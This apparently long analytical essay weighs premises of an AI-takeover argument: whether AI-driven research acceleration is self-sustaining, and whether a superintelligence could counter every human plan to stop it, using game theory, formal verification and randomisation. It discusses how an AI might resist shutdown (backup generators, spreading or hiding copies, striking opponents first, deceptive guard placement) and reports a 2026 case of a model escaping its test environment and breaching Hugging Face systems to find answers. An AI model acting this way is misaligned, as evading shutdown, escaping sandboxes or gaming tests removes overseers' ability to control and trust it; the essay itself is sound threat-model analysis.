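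The 15% threshold is just as fragile. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A 2026 estimate by Anson Ho, which covers the whole development process, is tenfold. Putting Ho's figure into the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%. A gain of 9% would exceed that, so this one reasonable change to the inputs can reverse the conclusion. If research inputs grew tenfold each year instead, while algorithms only tripled, the threshold would rise to about 32%.

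METR's later finding that the pace had doubled allows a check that doesn't start from a survey. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses that finding to infer how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If each contributed half of earlier progress and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and people. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, people must become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the figure today may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report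 about twelve.

These numbers look much larger than the fourfold gain behind the 9% because they measure labour alone. On Cotra's assumption about experiments, making people ten times as productive raises total research effort only about threefold. A threefold increase spread over the 16 or more points gained since February 2025 is at most about 7% per point. METR's finding is strong evidence that AI is speeding up research, but it does not raise the average gain above the 15% threshold.

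A loop well below the threshold could also double the pace of progress. Suppose growth in chips and staff alone would produce one unit of progress a year, and each unit leads to another half unit. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two, so progress would climb to twice its old pace and stay there as long as chips and staff kept growing. If each unit led to another 0.6, the pace would level off at two and a half times the old one. The sum has no limit only if each unit leads to at least one more.

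### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November, gives a record of the company's *pretraining loss*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki considers progress on this measure key to understanding the advance of AI.

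METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), appeared two days later. It covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

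OpenAI's models began improving much faster at predicting code, but the data do not show that AI caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes an explanation that does not require a feedback loop. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. When it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, and the company could train several larger models in quick succession on chips it already had. The timing fits, since OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If this explanation is right, improvement should slow once the accumulated research has been put to use. gw does not claim to know that it is right, but thinks anyone proposing another explanation should have to show that theirs is better.

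Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. In OpenAI's record, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. The slow first part of the record therefore doesn't mean that AI was improving slowly, and the break in February exaggerates the change in overall ability.

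The same commentary cautions that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though the commentary's author doubts it. General test scores do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note proposing the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which might account for the mismatch.

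### Diminishing returns and the missing "self"

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Naam (2026) estimated in September that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. The growing difficulty of the work could therefore be offsetting real gains from AI, which would explain why researchers report large gains while overall progress looks no faster than before.

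Naam estimates a much weaker loop than Cunningham and colleagues do, although he links to their model. If the loop must become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, each unit of progress now produces only 0.1 to 0.2 units more, which would eventually make progress 11% to 25% faster. METR's lowest estimate of the speed-up, 1.1 times, is consistent with this, but its central estimate of 1.9 times is not, unless most of the speed-up came from something other than a lasting loop. A one-off improvement, such as the arrival of good coding agents, could double the pace for a while, with the effect fading as the easy discoveries ran out.

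Cotra's calculation also weakens the argument from diminishing returns, because it already assumes that ideas are getting harder to find. If Anthropic's progress doubled anyway, AI's help has so far more than offset the added difficulty. Naam argued in part that the data showed no runaway acceleration, but he wrote before METR's assessment. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data were needed.

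In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the idea that AI is improving *itself*. An automated loop needs a signal to replace human judgment about whether a change is an improvement. Computers can supply this signal for code and mathematics, where they can check the answers, and companies train their models heavily on such tasks. Salvaggio argues that getting better at these tasks does not make models better at the rest of research. There is also a danger that many copies of one model will settle on the same ideas.

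Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment on open-ended research. The experimenters gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference. The human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question. They also persisted with approaches that had plainly failed.

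These results count against premise 1, on AI's ability to do the research, more than against premise 2. A laboratory where people choose every question could still cross the acceleration threshold if AI made the rest of their work fast enough, but human judgment would then become the bottleneck unless AI's judgment also improved. There are signs that it is improving. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and a single decision is much narrower than a research project.

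Salvaggio has a stronger point about the tests behind METR's estimate, which mostly have clear answers. The research group Epoch AI similarly warns that an earlier acceleration, which roughly coincided with the arrival of "reasoning" models in 2024, may have been smaller on tasks that are harder to check. Salvaggio also calls METR's report "commissioned by Anthropic" and notes that it came out shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic did have an interest in appearing to make fast progress, but METR took no payment, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

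### Whether progress would speed up by itself

No measurement from 2026 directly tests whether AI has crossed the acceleration threshold, because AI companies were adding chips, staff and money throughout. METR compared the average pace in two periods, and that comparison cannot show whether the pace rose once or is still rising.

Cotra thinks the speedup could keep rising quickly, because better models will probably speed researchers up even more. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding is a reason to take the extrapolation seriously, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine it.

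The evidence supports the claim that the loop exists and is getting stronger. AI companies are using far more computing to run AI researchers, their staff report larger gains than they did in the spring, and METR's central estimate is hard to explain without a substantial contribution from AI. Nobody has shown that the loop has crossed the acceleration threshold, but the estimates are too rough to rule it out. Cunningham and colleagues say the most helpful figures would be how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The companies could measure all of these but have published very little.

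## What it means to have an answer to every plan

Suppose that self-improvement does produce a superintelligence. Under premise 3, it can foresee the plans people make against it, and some people who accept this imagine that it has worked out every plan in advance. That could mean at least four different things:

1. *Listing* every plan that opponents could adopt.
2. *Predicting* which plan they will adopt.
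3. *Replying* to each plan once it becomes visible.
4. Holding a *winning strategy*, a single complete rule for what to do in every situation, which defeats all of the plans.

Suppose the authorities plan to stop an AI by cutting the power to its data centre. An AI that can list plans has the power cut on its list, along with sabotage, court orders and everything else. One that can predict knows that the authorities have chosen the power cut, and perhaps the day they will do it. One that can reply starts its generators when the power fails. One with a winning strategy has arranged things so that no plan, including the power cut, would work.

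Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. A beginner can list White's 20 legal first moves in chess without knowing a good reply to any of them. Forecasters can predict where a hurricane will land but can't turn it back. A backup generator starts whatever caused the blackout, without predicting anything. So a system might foresee every plan against it and be unable to stop any of them, and a system that foresaw no particular plan could still be very hard to switch off.

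### A counter for each plan, or one for all of them

Every lock in a building can have a key that opens it without any one key opening them all. A separate key can be chosen to suit each lock, but a single key has to be picked first and then fit every lock. Logicians call "for every" and "there is" quantifiers, and changing their order changes the claim.

Suppose people have two plans for stopping an AI. They could cut the power in the region where it runs, which it could survive by spreading copies of itself widely. Or they could search the world's computers for unauthorised copies, which it could survive by keeping to one well-hidden machine. Each plan has a counter, but no single arrangement counters both, because the AI can't both spread out and stay on one machine. If people carried out both plans at once, the AI might have no counter.

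If the AI can wait to see which plan people choose, it can spread out if they prepare a blackout and hide if they start a search. This conditional rule is a single strategy that covers both plans, but it works only if the AI notices the preparations in time to respond. If the AI has to commit beforehand, it must guess which plan people will choose. Prediction therefore matters most when a counter takes longer to prepare than the plan takes to carry out.

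### Games with fully known rules

The idea of having an answer to every plan is most plausible in chess and similar board games, because the rules fix every legal move in advance, both players see the whole board, and they take turns making one move at a time.

In a much simpler game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The way to analyse it is to start from the end:

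| Stones left | Player to move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wins | takes the last stone |
| 2 | wins | takes both |
| 3 | loses | must leave 1 or 2, and the opponent wins from either |
| 4 | wins | takes one, leaving 3 |
| 5 | wins | takes two, leaving 3 |
| 6 | loses | must leave 4 or 5, and the opponent wins from either |

This method is called *backward induction*. A game that starts with four stones has only five possible sequences of moves, which form a small tree. The first player takes one stone. If the opponent then takes one, the first player takes the remaining two, and if the opponent takes two, the first player takes the last one.

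The same reasoning applies to any finite game with no element of chance in which two players with opposed aims take turns and can see every earlier move. Either one player can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. This result is known as *Zermelo's theorem*, after a 1913 paper on chess by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016) explains that chess counts as finite because the pieces can be arranged on the board in a limited number of ways and the game ends in a draw if a position is repeated often enough.

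Schwalbe and Walker (1997) write in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* that the usual account of the theorem's origin is partly wrong. Zermelo did not use backward induction, which seems to have first appeared in a proof in 1944. He mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position would need to win. The clear statement of the theorem came from the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár in the late 1920s.

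In these games, reversing the order of the quantifiers is valid. Suppose that for every strategy Black has, White has one that beats it. Then Black has no strategy that guarantees even a draw, so by Zermelo's theorem White must have a single strategy that beats everything Black could do. This result favors the strong claim, but the theorem requires that each player see every move in time to answer it. In rock-paper-scissors, where the players choose simultaneously, every choice has a counter, so no choice beats all three.

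A player with a winning strategy also doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do. Schwalbe and Walker describe a winning position as one from which a player can enforce a win "no matter what strategy the other player may employ". The first player in the four-stone game doesn't need to know how skilled the opponent is. A winning strategy can also be a short rule instead of a list of replies. With a million stones, the number of possible games is more than 200,000 digits long, but a player who always leaves a multiple of three will always win. People who argue that an AI would be unstoppable because it could model human minds in detail are describing an ability to predict, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a winning strategy.

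Zermelo's theorem also implies that skill cannot rescue a lost position. Even a superintelligence would lose if it had to move with three stones left against someone who knows the rule. Similarly, an AI could be in a position where people can switch it off without having to do anything difficult first. It could then avoid being switched off only if they made a mistake. People often make mistakes, so this is a much better objection to the strong claim than to the weaker one.

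### What it costs to solve a game

Zermelo's theorem guarantees that at least one player in chess has an unbeatable strategy, but it gives no practical way to find one. Mathematicians also know that the first player can always win the board game Hex, but nobody knows how to do so on large boards.

The most famous success is checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes an effort that began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak. The researchers worked backwards through all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and stored the result of each. They also searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached stored positions. They found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their program has an explicit strategy that never loses, so no future machine, however intelligent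 it is, will beat it at checkers. The strategy guarantees only a draw, though, and if the opponent blunders, the stored proof may not show how to win.

The forward search had to examine only about 10^14 positions, or one in every five million in the game. One reason is that a player's strategy must answer every move the opponent could make but needs only one good move at each of the player's turns. If a game lasts ten turns with ten legal moves at each, there are ten billion ways to play it, but a strategy for one side has to cover only 100,000 of them.

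Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, later proved that Othello, a larger game with roughly 10^28 positions, is also a draw. The proof required searching far fewer positions than earlier research had predicted. Smaller games now take little computing power to solve. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) reports taking 47 hours and 128 gigabytes of memory to compute whether each position in Connect Four is won, drawn or lost.

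Chess is much bigger. Schaeffer and colleagues put it at between 10^40 and 10^50 positions. A computer that examined a billion billion positions every second would need about 300 trillion years to go through the lower figure. But a game with more positions isn't always harder to solve. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a version of chess on a five-by-five board is a draw, and a person can check the proof by hand even though the game is about as large as checkers. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel points out that nim, a relative of the stone game with several piles, can have more moves than chess yet has a very easy winning strategy. Chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has found.

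Elon Musk predicted in September 2026 that chess "will be fully solved one day", arguing that the number of moves that are "not utterly stupid" is tiny. Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, agrees in part, since chess programs do discard most moves quickly. But a solution also has to refute the opponent's moves that look stupid, because one of them could turn out to be brilliant.

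Chess generalized to boards of any size is also provably hard. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) show in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n\*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N* that, without the rule that allows a draw after fifty quiet moves, the time needed to find perfect play eventually exceeds every fixed power of the board's width as the board grows. There is "provably no polynomial-time algorithm", as a contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics puts it in *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*. The limit also applies to a superintelligence, because the proof doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture that a clever algorithm might one day refute, as many other results about hard problems do.

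The theorem gives no figure for the ordinary eight-by-eight board, and it concerns the hardest positions, while many others may be easy. But it counts against the strong claim because it shows that finding the perfect answer can be beyond any computer anyone could build, even when the rules are fixed and nothing is hidden.

This hardly affects the weaker claim, because a player can win without a perfect answer. In Go, the gap between strong play and perfect play is wide. According to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), earlier researchers had solved the five-by-five board and most rectangular boards of up to 30 points, whereas the standard board has 361. Programs nevertheless play at a superhuman level on the full board because they make fewer mistakes than people do. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) notes that such programs still make mistakes, some of which opponents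 can exploit.

### Software that is proved secure

Outside games, nobody supplies a complete list of legal moves. Engineers have come closest to an answer to every attack with *formal verification*. They describe a program and its surroundings in mathematics, state what the program must always or never do, and have a computer check a proof that it complies.

This is much stronger than testing. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an auditor to search for errors in AI-written repairs to real software and found that 26.8% of those that had passed every test were faulty. Even that auditor could only look for an input that broke the program, while a proof establishes that no such input exists. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes verification as certifying the absence of certain errors "on all inputs within scope".

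A leading example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Its proofs show that, within a mathematical model, no program can change data without permission (integrity) or read it without permission (confidentiality). This amounts to a winning strategy within that model, and nobody had to list the attacks or predict which one a hacker would choose.

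A system with a valid proof can still fail because of something outside the model. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions: the hardware works as described, about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and devices that can write directly to memory don't misbehave. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model contains every channel through which information could leak, which the developers acknowledge is false. The model leaves out timing, for example, so an attacker may be able to work out a secret from how long the computer takes to do something, even though the proof is valid.

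Engineers can also prove the wrong thing. The seL4 developers warn that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives an example from security software written by AI agents. One routine packed two bits of a message into each number, which was correct only for the smallest version of the encryption scheme. The specification contained the same misreading, so every proof succeeded. Ordinary tests on the larger versions exposed the mistake.

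Researchers dispute how often this happens. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) defends the record of two cryptographic libraries, HACL* and libcrux. In nine years of use, developers found mistakes in HACL*'s specifications only twice, and most of its bugs were in small unverified parts. Bhargavan wrote in February that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had documented thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, but four were in the verified specifications and proofs. Both papers support using verification and place most failures at the edge of what the engineers had verified.

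### Whether a better model would help

A proponent can answer that these are human oversights. A superintelligence would know about timing attacks, read the encryption standard correctly and check the start-up code, so its model of the world would have far fewer gaps.

There is good evidence that better models close holes. The original paper on the kernel, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, was correct. The developers later verified the machine code too, at least on some types of processor, so users of those processors no longer need to trust the compiler. They believe engineers could, in theory, eliminate every specific assumption on their current list.

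But each repair depends on further assumptions. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes work to prove that the kernel prevents a class of timing leaks. The proof relies entirely on a new "contract" about how the hardware behaves, and someone then has to show that the hardware meets it. The seL4 developers accept that some basic assumptions about the physical world will always remain. They mention cosmic rays, which can change a computer's memory at random.

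*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a proof covers every course of events its model allows, but can't show that the model has left nothing important out. Enlarging the model raises the same question about the larger one. Testing in the real world helps, but some conditions are too rare or dangerous to try, and others don't exist yet. Adversaries also change what they do, and may invent a tool that the finished model doesn't include.

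Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for narrow, closed problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a proof can cover all of them. But the proof covers only the arithmetic, and determining whether the circuit overheats requires a larger model.

This argument is about what anyone can certify, and it doesn't show that every model has a fatal omission. A superintelligence's model might happen to contain everything that matters, so the strong claim could be true even if the system couldn't prove it. But anyone who asserts the strong claim needs a reason to believe that nothing is missing, and great intelligence is only a reason to expect fewer omissions.

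A better model strengthens the weaker claim much more. People have to find a hole to exploit it, and a superintelligence would probably have closed the ones that are easy for people to find. It could also watch for surprises and respond to them, as good engineers do when they add alarms and backups to verified software. Any remaining holes might then be ones its opponents never discover.

People who try to contain an AI face the same difficulty. Krentsel and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that the evaluators had assumed it could not escape. The model exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The evaluators had to close every route out because the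 model needed only one. An AI that had to defeat every possible plan against it would be in the evaluators' position.

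## Opponents who hide, randomise and react

Chess players see each move before they have to answer it, but people who wanted to stop an AI would try to conceal their plan until it was too late for the AI to respond. They could also leave part of the decision to chance, or change the plan when they noticed that the AI had prepared for it. Of these three tactics, randomising is the hardest to overcome with superior intelligence.

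### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them at the same time. One player, the predictor, wins if the pennies match, and the other, the evader, wins if they differ. If the predictor can foresee the evader's choice, the evader will always lose.

Suppose the evader flips the penny instead of choosing. Heads now matches half the time, and so does tails. Since both choices do equally well, there is no clever way to choose between them, and the predictor wins 50% of the time however intelligent it is. If the evader shows heads with probability p and the predictor shows heads with probability q, the chance of a match is

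pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When p is 1/2, this equals 1/2 for every value of q. If p were 0.6, a predictor who always showed heads would win 60% of the time.

A rule that gives each action a probability is called a *mixed strategy*. The evader can safely announce this one in advance, because knowing that someone will flip a fair coin doesn't help anyone guess how it will land. Flipping the coin also ends the contest over who can think one step further, because it leaves no reasoning for an opponent to reconstruct. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* illustrates that contest with Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other thinks he is thinking, which can go on forever.

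The general result is the *minimax theorem*, which grew out of work that von Neumann published in 1928. It covers finite two-player games that are *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Let E(x, y) be the first player's average gain when the players use mixed strategies x and y. Then

max_x min_y E(x, y) = min_y max_x E(x, y) = V

On the left, the first player commits to x, and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so neither player loses anything if the other learns their best mixed strategy in advance. The number V is called the *value* of the game. A mixed strategy can therefore guarantee an average result, but not a win, against anything the opponent does, even in rock-paper-scissors, where any single choice can be beaten.

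In *Game Theory, Alive*, Karlin and Peres (2015) show how to find the value of a game in which one player hides either one coin in the left hand or two in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps what is in it. If the hider uses the left hand with probability y, picking left gains y coins on average and picking right gains 2(1 − y). These are equal when y is 2/3, and the hider then loses 2/3 of a coin on average whatever the other player does.

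A game's value depends on its rules and stakes, so a superintelligence could do no better than that value against a person who used the best mixed strategy. This limit helps people little if the value is terrible for them, as in a game where every available plan fails and choosing among them at random therefore fails too.

### Three guards and four sites

Suppose an AI would stop working if it lost any one of its four sites. It has three guards, each of whom can stop any attack on one site. Its opponents choose which site to attack by rolling a four-sided die. One site has no guard, so the attack succeeds one time in four, however well the AI reasons about where to put the guards.

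If the opponents make five independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (3/4)^5, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. The strong claim is false in this game, because no placement of the guards reliably defeats a plan to roll the die and attack.

Hiding works in much the same way. In one of Karlin and Peres's examples, a submarine occupies two neighbouring squares of a three-by-three grid, and a bomber that can't see it drops one bomb. The submarine does best by choosing at random among the eight positions that avoid the centre. The bomber then hits it at most a quarter of the time.

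Opponents can improve their chances by finding more targets. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives a Cold War example. The Soviet Union might bomb either of two American cities, and the United States can protect only one, with a 75% chance of success. Its chance of stopping the attack is half of that, or 37.5%. If three more cities are possible targets, the chance falls to a fifth of 75%, or 15%. Scriven advises the attacker to enlarge the set of options, conceal it and choose from it at random.

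### How a superintelligence could change the game

A proponent can reply that these odds come from the rules of the game, and that a superintelligence would change the rules. It could watch its opponents' preparations, add guards or strike first.

Suppose surveillance reveals the target 80% of the time, early enough to move a guard there. An attack then succeeds only 5% of the time, when surveillance fails and the die roll lands on the unguarded site.

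| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success, no warning | Chance with warning 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% |
| 5 | 76% | 23% |
| 10 | 94% | 40% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 64% |

Surveillance can't reveal a decision that nobody has made yet. The opponents could prepare attacks on all four sites and roll the die at the last moment. The AI would then know an attack was coming but not where. But preparing four attacks takes more people and equipment than preparing one, so the AI is more likely to notice.

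A fourth guard would win the game for the AI. With g guards and n sites, a random attack succeeds with probability 1 − g/n, which is zero when every site has a guard. The AI needs the means to supply the guards, which is a matter for premise 4, and it has to know every site it depends on. If it has overlooked one, its opponents can attack there unopposed.

The most serious part of the reply is that the AI could strike first. The die conceals which site the opponents will attack, but not who they are. If the AI finds and disables them all after the first attempt, their chance of success stays at 25%. If it does so before the first attempt, their chance is zero. Five independent attempts require people who remain free, equipped and willing to try again after each failure.

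So the AI can escape the one-in-four risk only by reaching a position where none of its opponents' options work. Intelligence would help it get there, as would guards, sensors and time. The weaker claim is still plausible, since real opponents may have one or two workable plans and no secure way to prepare them.

### How random people manage to be

A die helps only the people who use it. Those who try to act randomly without one usually leave a pattern.

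The largest body of evidence comes from a physics experiment, reported in *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), in which Abellán, Acín and colleagues needed unpredictable human decisions to set their measuring instruments. They recruited about 100,000 people to type zeros and ones in an online game. The game's software guessed each digit in advance and scored players on how well they avoided being predicted. The players typed more than 97 million digits. About 52% were zeros, so always guessing zero would hardly have beaten chance. But neighbouring digits differed about 64% of the time, because people switch too often when they are trying to look random. A predictor could have matched that rate by always guessing that the next digit would differ from the last, and one that also used each player's past digits might have done better.

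Rock-paper-scissors players seem harder to predict. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) analyses 61,335 strings of five throws. Naive guesses about how a string would continue had an error of 0.8165. A lookup table, the paper's benchmark for the best achievable prediction, reduced the error only to 0.8120. But five throws are too few to reveal longer-term habits, so the result doesn't rule out a much better predictor with a long record of one player.

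How well people predict an opponent is also a poor guide to how well a machine could. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) models an experiment in which people failed to adapt to complex patterns in an opponent's throws. A better predictor could exploit patterns that no human opponent would notice.

People may sometimes act more randomly when they face another person. In *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026) had nine participants play 108 matches of 300 throws against each other, and scored each player's throws higher the fewer repeated patterns they contained. Participants had scored at most 84 against a random computer program. Most of their scores against each other were lower than that, but a few were higher. Nine participants are too few to establish much, and a sequence with few repeated patterns may still be predictable in other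 ways.

Kim and colleagues note that people have long used dice, coins and cards when they wanted randomness, perhaps because they recognised their own limits. These studies therefore support the weaker claim more than the strong one. People who improvise will probably be easier to predict than they think, but a die is easy to use, and it removes the pattern as long as they follow the result and don't roll again because it looks wrong.

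### An agent set on proving the predictor wrong

Scriven thought he could prove the stronger claim that even a predictor with complete knowledge can't foresee certain choices, and that this doesn't depend on randomness. He imagined an agent that cares more about proving predictions wrong than about which option it gets. The agent knows everything the predictor knows about it and can work out what follows from that information before it has to choose.

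Suppose the information implies that the agent will turn left. The agent works this out and turns right, so the prediction is false. It likewise turns left if the information implies that it will turn right. The information must therefore lead to a false prediction or to none. Keeping the prediction secret or reversing it at the last moment doesn't help the predictor, because the agent can calculate both the prediction and the reversal.

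The argument works only if the agent learns the prediction or can compute it. In a 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson showed that Scriven also assumed that the predictor and the agent could both have enough computing power at once. The predictor needs enough to finish its prediction, because otherwise its failure may only mean that it ran out of time. The agent needs enough to duplicate that prediction. But each is calculating what the other will do, so the amount each needs depends on how much the other has. Lewis and Richardson found no reason to believe Scriven's assumption.

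Suppose, for illustration, that each side needs twice as many steps of calculation as the other can perform. Then at most one side can finish. If the agent can perform 1,000 steps and the predictor 2,000, only the predictor finishes, and its prediction stands. If the agent can instead perform 4,000 steps, only the agent finishes, and the predictor fails.

Scriven needed a single agent who could evade every predictor. For every predictor there may be some agent with enough computing power to evade it, but it doesn't follow that one agent could evade them all. Lewis and Richardson considered giving the agent unlimited time, but replied that it might then have to calculate forever, which they did not accept as possible even in principle.

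Their reply weakens the hope that people could outguess a superintelligence. With far more computing power, it would finish predicting what they will do long before they could duplicate the prediction. Scriven's argument is more relevant to a conflict between two AI systems, where the system being predicted might have more computing power than the predictor.

People can still learn the AI's prediction without calculating it themselves if the AI's actions reveal it. In the guards example, opponents who can see where the three guards are will attack the fourth site. If the guards can't move in time, the attack succeeds every time instead of one time in four. To prevent this, the AI would have to hide its preparations as carefully as its opponents do.

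Secret knowledge creates a similar problem, because using it can reveal it. During the Second World War, Polish and British codebreakers could read German messages, but Karlin and Peres point out that acting on them risked showing the Germans that their code was broken. Scriven advises a predictor with secret information to save it until the gain from using it is very large. An AI that foiled every minor plot might teach its opponents how it was watching them, so it might let minor plots go ahead and act only against a major one.

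An agent who can't compute the prediction can still choose at random, which leaves the predictor a one-in-n chance of guessing right among n options. Lewis and Richardson accept this and add that the agent is then only as unpredictable as the randomising device. With 20 options, the predictor would guess right only 5% of the time, so Scriven's cleverer agent would gain little over one who randomises well.

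### Predictions that change what they predict

People can upset a forecast without trying to defy it. In *performative prediction*, a prediction influences the outcome it is about. For example, a poll that shows one candidate far ahead may persuade some people to vote for the underdog.

The usual way to judge a predictor is by its average error on data that stay the same whatever it predicts. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, summarise a framework by Perdomo and others that drops this assumption. The *performative risk* of a predictor f is

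PR(f) = E[ℓ(f, z)], with z drawn from D(f)

Here z is an outcome, ℓ is the error that the predictor f makes on it, and E is the average. D(f) is the distribution of outcomes once people respond to f. Changing f to reduce its error also changes the outcomes, so a predictor that fitted the old data well may fit the new data badly.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reaction to a forecast. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote will be 66 − 0.2x percent if the published forecast is x percent. A forecast of 55% will then be correct, because 66 − 0.2 × 55 = 55. The economist Herbert Simon showed that correct public forecasts can exist under certain conditions. Scriven objected that voters' reactions may jump at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but supporters making up four percentage points of the vote will switch sides if the published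 forecast is that the candidate will win. No published forecast of the winner can then be right, because forecasting a win leads to a loss with 48% and forecasting a loss leads to a win with 52%.

The pollster could still make a correct prediction by keeping it private. Similarly, people could react to an AI's private predictions only if its actions revealed them. The AI might also exploit people's reactions. Suppose it knew that its opponents would attack whichever site looked unguarded. It could leave two of its three guards in plain view, hide the third, and put a dummy at the site with no guard. The opponents would then attack the site with the hidden guard. Steering people into one response can be easier than predicting which of many they will choose unprompted.

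### "Prediction Is Not Participation"

Trivedi and colleagues use performative prediction as part of a larger argument. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its makers train it to treat the world as a fixed source of data, and they argue that even a superintelligence of this kind would be unlikely to cooperate well with others. One could object that a capable enough system would simply predict how everyone else was going to adapt. Under the heading "Prediction Is Not Participation", they give three reasons why it could not:

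- *Novelty*: nobody has seen how people behave when a system this capable operates among them, so past data can't show it.
- *Reflexivity*: people who expect the system to predict them may change their behaviour in response.
- *Combinatorial explosion*: the possible combinations of what many people, institutions and other AI systems might do are too numerous to model.

Exploiting a pattern in opponents' behaviour can destroy the pattern, because opponents adapt. Suppose an AI gets better at blocking one method of attack and gains ten points on some measure of security. If its opponents respond by switching to another method that lowers its score by fifteen, the improvement has left it worse off. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens when the harm from opponents' adaptations outweighs the direct gain.

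They also deny that more computing power would solve the problem. Decades of better modelling have not made financial markets predictable over long periods, because traders respond to the forecasts. A system that models its opponents' model of itself eventually has to stop the regress by treating some part of their behaviour as fixed.

These are good objections to the claim that an AI could foresee everything in a long contest with opponents who watch it and adapt, but they are much weaker against a system that wants only to win. Trivedi and colleagues ask whether many parties can reach arrangements that work well for them all. A hostile system could leave empty restaurants, failed markets and angry citizens and still achieve its goal. They also argue that the public must accept a system's decisions as legitimate, but this would not restrain a system that could impose them by force.

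Novelty would matter most at the start of a conflict, when neither side had fought one like it before. Even then, the AI could reason from what it knew about people, equipment and organisations, without records of similar conflicts. Trivedi and colleagues themselves describe how people adapt as uncertain in detail but "predictable in kind". A system that expected power cuts could build generators without knowing who would cut the power or when.

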